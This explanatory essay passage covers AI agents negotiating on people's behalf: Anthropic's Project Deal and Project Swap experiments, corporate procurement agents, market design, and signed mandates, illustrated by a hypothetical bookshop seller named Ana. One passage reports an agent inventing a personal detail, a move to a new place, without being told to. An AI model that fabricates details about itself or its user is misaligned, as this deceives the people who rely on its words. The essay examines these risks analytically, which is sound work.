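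Some deals involved no money. One employee's agent offered a free day with the employee's dog, explaining that this wasn't a purchase. Another employee's agent accepted after a long exchange, and the two employees later spent the day together with the dog. The outing added nothing to the market's $4,000 turnover, so a researcher who judged the market by that figure would have missed one of its more successful deals.

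The agents also made things up while arranging it. One apologised for a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Nobody had told it to lie, and it gained nothing obvious by doing so. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a person chatting online and had lost track of its role as an agent. A dog owner deciding whether to trust someone with her pet may rely on what that person appears to say about their life, so even an invention that seems harmless could mislead her.

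Ana's agent could do more damage in the same way. If it told the buyer that she had cried when she signed the draft, the buyer might respond with real sympathy and later learn that she hadn't. A sensible rule would let the agent describe her life and feelings only in terms she has supplied or approved. Compliance would be easy to check afterwards by comparing the conversation with her instructions.

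Another participant told Claude to buy a present for itself for under $5. Claude chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3, and the seller brought them to the office. No score sheet would have included that wish. Claude could act on it because the participant had stated it plainly and it didn't conflict with anything else the participant wanted. Ana's wishes will more often conflict with one another or with the price.

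### Trading on taste

Anthropic's second market, Project Swap, depended much more on taste. According to Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), 201 employees each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy over the summer.

Participants also ranked ten books themselves, so Anthropic could check the agents against these rankings. The agents agreed with their users on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of the 45 possible pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat. An agent would still choose the wrong book of two almost four times in ten, although some of those mistakes would be between books that the reader liked about equally.

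Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to such gaps in the agents' knowledge, which better negotiation can't fix. If an agent believes its user wants a biography when she would much prefer a novel, negotiating skilfully makes her more likely to get the biography.

Anthropic then reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. In Colliander's account, half of the agents were told to be ruthless and the other half to see that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku with the more powerful Opus improved the score by about 0.12, six times as much.

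The comparison was between two attitudes, and neither instruction told the agent anything about its user's taste, so the result doesn't show that instructions in general hardly matter. Since missing information caused most of the shortfall, a sentence such as "she has already read everything by this author" could help far more than an order to be ruthless. Ana would likewise do better to tell her agent about the staff than to tell it to be tough.

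Some of the cooperative agents knowingly took books their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get one, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026). As in the chip-trading games, this generosity came from the researchers' instructions, so the users may not have shared it. The score counts only how much each user wanted the book, so it falls by the same amount whether or not the user would have wanted to be generous.

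The small gain from ruthlessness suggests that agents gave up little by being considerate in this market, but that might not hold elsewhere. The ruthless agents had considerate ones to trade with, and an agent that goes out of its way to help others may lose much more in a market where no other agent does. The stakes were also very low, since the worst result was a disappointing book to read over the summer.

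The ranking left out anything people felt about the book they were giving away. Someone might want a favourite novel to go to a reader who would love it, much as Ana wants a buyer who will look after the shop. An agent could pursue that wish but would earn no points for succeeding. The ranking also recorded which books people expected to like. Asking them again in the autumn would show whether they had enjoyed the books their agents got them.

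### Negotiating with suppliers

Companies have gone much further than these experiments. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone as using AI agents to negotiate more binding contracts than any human team could handle. The article also says that rules for governing these agents lag behind their use.

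The number of contracts affects what we should compare the agents with. If no purchasing manager would have called a small supplier, the agent is not replacing a personal relationship. It may give the supplier its first chance to ask for anything, but it may also bring haggling into an arrangement that both sides had been content to renew without discussion. We cannot tell from the number of contracts or the savings which happens more often.

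Purchasing contracts usually cover more than price, but many of the other terms have a fairly obvious price of their own. Suppose a buyer wants to pay a supplier's €10,000 invoice after 60 days instead of 30. If the supplier borrows at 9% a year, the delay costs it

€10,000 × 0.09 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ €74

A price increase of €74 would make up for it. So an agent that trades payment dates against prices handles several issues, but may not handle any non-monetary preferences. The supplier might care much more about having a named person to call when a delivery goes wrong, or not having to prove its worth to a computer every year after two decades of good service. If the software offers a fixed menu of terms, the supplier may have no way to raise either point.

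Companies can easily report how much money they saved and how many suppliers reached a deal. Measuring the effect on relationships would take longer. A company could check whether suppliers who had dealt with the agent were still supplying it two years later, and whether they gave it priority when goods were scarce. It would need to compare them with similar suppliers who had kept their old terms, because suppliers who agree to negotiate with software may already have a better relationship with the company.

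A satisfaction survey would need similar care. A small firm that depends on Walmart for much of its income has good reason to praise the new system to Walmart. An outside researcher who promised confidentiality would probably hear more complaints. Reports from the companies that sell the software need the same caution.

A firm also has no single set of preferences for its agent to learn. The purchasing department may want a lower price, while the warehouse managers want a supplier who answers the phone. If only purchasing writes the instructions, they will leave out what the warehouse managers want, just as Ana's instructions left out the staff.

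### What a market lets people say

An agent may understand its user perfectly and still be unable to express their preferences, because most markets accept only a few kinds of information. For example, a seller on a stock exchange can state a price and a quantity, but not that she would rather sell to someone who will vote against a merger.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) traces how trading rules changed as markets moved from floor traders to AI agents. In Aldridge's account, each new technology changed the main constraint on market design, which was first how rationally traders behaved, then how fast they were, then who controlled the order of transactions, and is now how many dimensions of their preferences participants can report. Aldridge also argues that the technical protocols for commerce between agents lack an allocation layer to decide who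 gets what.

The missing layer would matter to Ana if she had several buyers. Suppose one offers €90,000 and would let the staff go, while another offers €80,000 and would keep them. A market that records only prices would match her with the first, although she values that deal at €90,000 and the other at €95,000. Even an agent that knew this could not correct the match if the market made it before the agents began to talk.

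Adding a field for the staff would solve this problem, but no designer could provide a field for every wish. Sellers could write anything in a free-text box, including a sentence about the diaries, but the market would then need a language model to interpret it. More detail would also reveal more about the seller to every buyer. For Aldridge, the central question about markets is whether they can allocate goods efficiently and fairly without making participants reveal everything they know and want.

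Payment raises a separate difficulty. Software can block a payment only on grounds it can check when the money moves, such as whether the price is within a limit or the recipient is on a list of approved sellers. It can't check on the day of the sale whether the staff will still have their jobs eleven months later.

Ana could make this wish enforceable by requiring a deposit that the buyer would lose if it dismissed the staff within the year. The deposit would have to be more than 6, the amount the buyer would save by dismissing them. A similar deposit could work for any promise that a third party can verify later, but not for courtesy or for a wish that the shop go to someone who loves books.

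### Learning from lawyers

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had been consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate for people. The details come from unnamed people who know the company or its thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to Colliander's summary of the report, the company wants to understand how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. The agents might haggle over goods, settle disputes with customer service or negotiate a salary.

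Anthropic is also weighing how often an agent should check in with its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents. 凤凰网 describes this as work on "negotiation norms" between models, which should be sceptical but not excessively distrustful. Both extremes would hurt Ana, because an agent that trusted everyone might answer a trick request for its three best offers, while one that trusted nobody might treat the buyer's sincere offer to name the reading room after her mother as another trick.

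Existing rules for human agents offer some guidance, but some are mostly about money. The Project Swap report notes that an American stockbroker has to seek the best available price. If Ana's agent had only that duty, it would have to prefer 97.5 without the staff to 87 with them, although the second deal is worth more to her. Price is a reasonable test for a broker selling shares, because shares are interchangeable and the client rarely cares who buys them. A duty for agents in general would have to refer to the client's instructions instead.

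The researchers also note that brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need an equivalent certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. The second test would be new, since licensing exams don't test how well an adviser understands a particular client, such as Ana.

Such a test could resemble the book ranking. For each of 20 pairs of draft contracts, the agent would predict which one Ana prefers, and she would then give her own answers. An agent guessing at random would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so 15 would be a reasonable pass mark. If each answer were independent, an agent that was right 61% of the time, as in Project Swap, would pass about one time in seven.

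A pass mark alone would treat every mistake as equally serious, but an agent that got 19 pairs right and sold the diaries in the last one should fail. Ana would therefore have to say which pairs the agent must get right to pass.

Certification would probably be most helpful to people who are least able to judge their agents. Michelle Vaccaro, who helped run the MIT competition between negotiating agents, told the Financial Times that powerful models could give negotiating skill to people who have never been able to afford a representative. But she warned that the gap in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources. In Project Deal, people with the weaker agent got worse prices but were nearly as satisfied, so they can't be relied on to complain.

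### A signed mandate

According to the Financial Times report, Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney. The table shows how such a document might record some of Ana's wishes.

| Ana's wish | What the mandate could say | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A deal that beats her other offer | Accept 85, or 70 if the staff stay | Software, before signing |
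| Jobs for the staff | Do not drop the staff clause without asking me | Software, before signing |
| The diaries | No sale, loan or copying, whatever the offer | Software for plain cases, Ana for disguised ones |
| Courtesy | No threats, no invented rival offers | Someone reads the conversation afterwards |
| No distressing messages | Refuse cash offers for the diaries and tell me at the end | The agent's record of offers |

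A signature would help mainly when something went wrong. If the agent sold the diaries, Ana could show she had forbidden it, and if it dropped the name, the company behind the agent could show she had allowed it. But the document can contain only what she thought to mention. A person who signs a form listing price, staff and name may also assume the agent has covered everything important, and be less likely to bring up the diaries as a result.

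Signing could also make the instructions harder to change. Ana may feel differently about the name after reading the buyer's letter, and a mandate that takes a day to amend would hold the agent to her old view. A short list of fixed rules, with the rest left to ordinary conversation, would avoid most of this.

Ana should keep her prices private, but she would gain by showing the buyer the line about the diaries, since the buyer would then know that her refusal was not a tactic and could stop asking. So the mandate should have one part that the buyer can see, covering what the agent may not sell and how it has to behave, and another part with the prices that only Ana and her agent can see.
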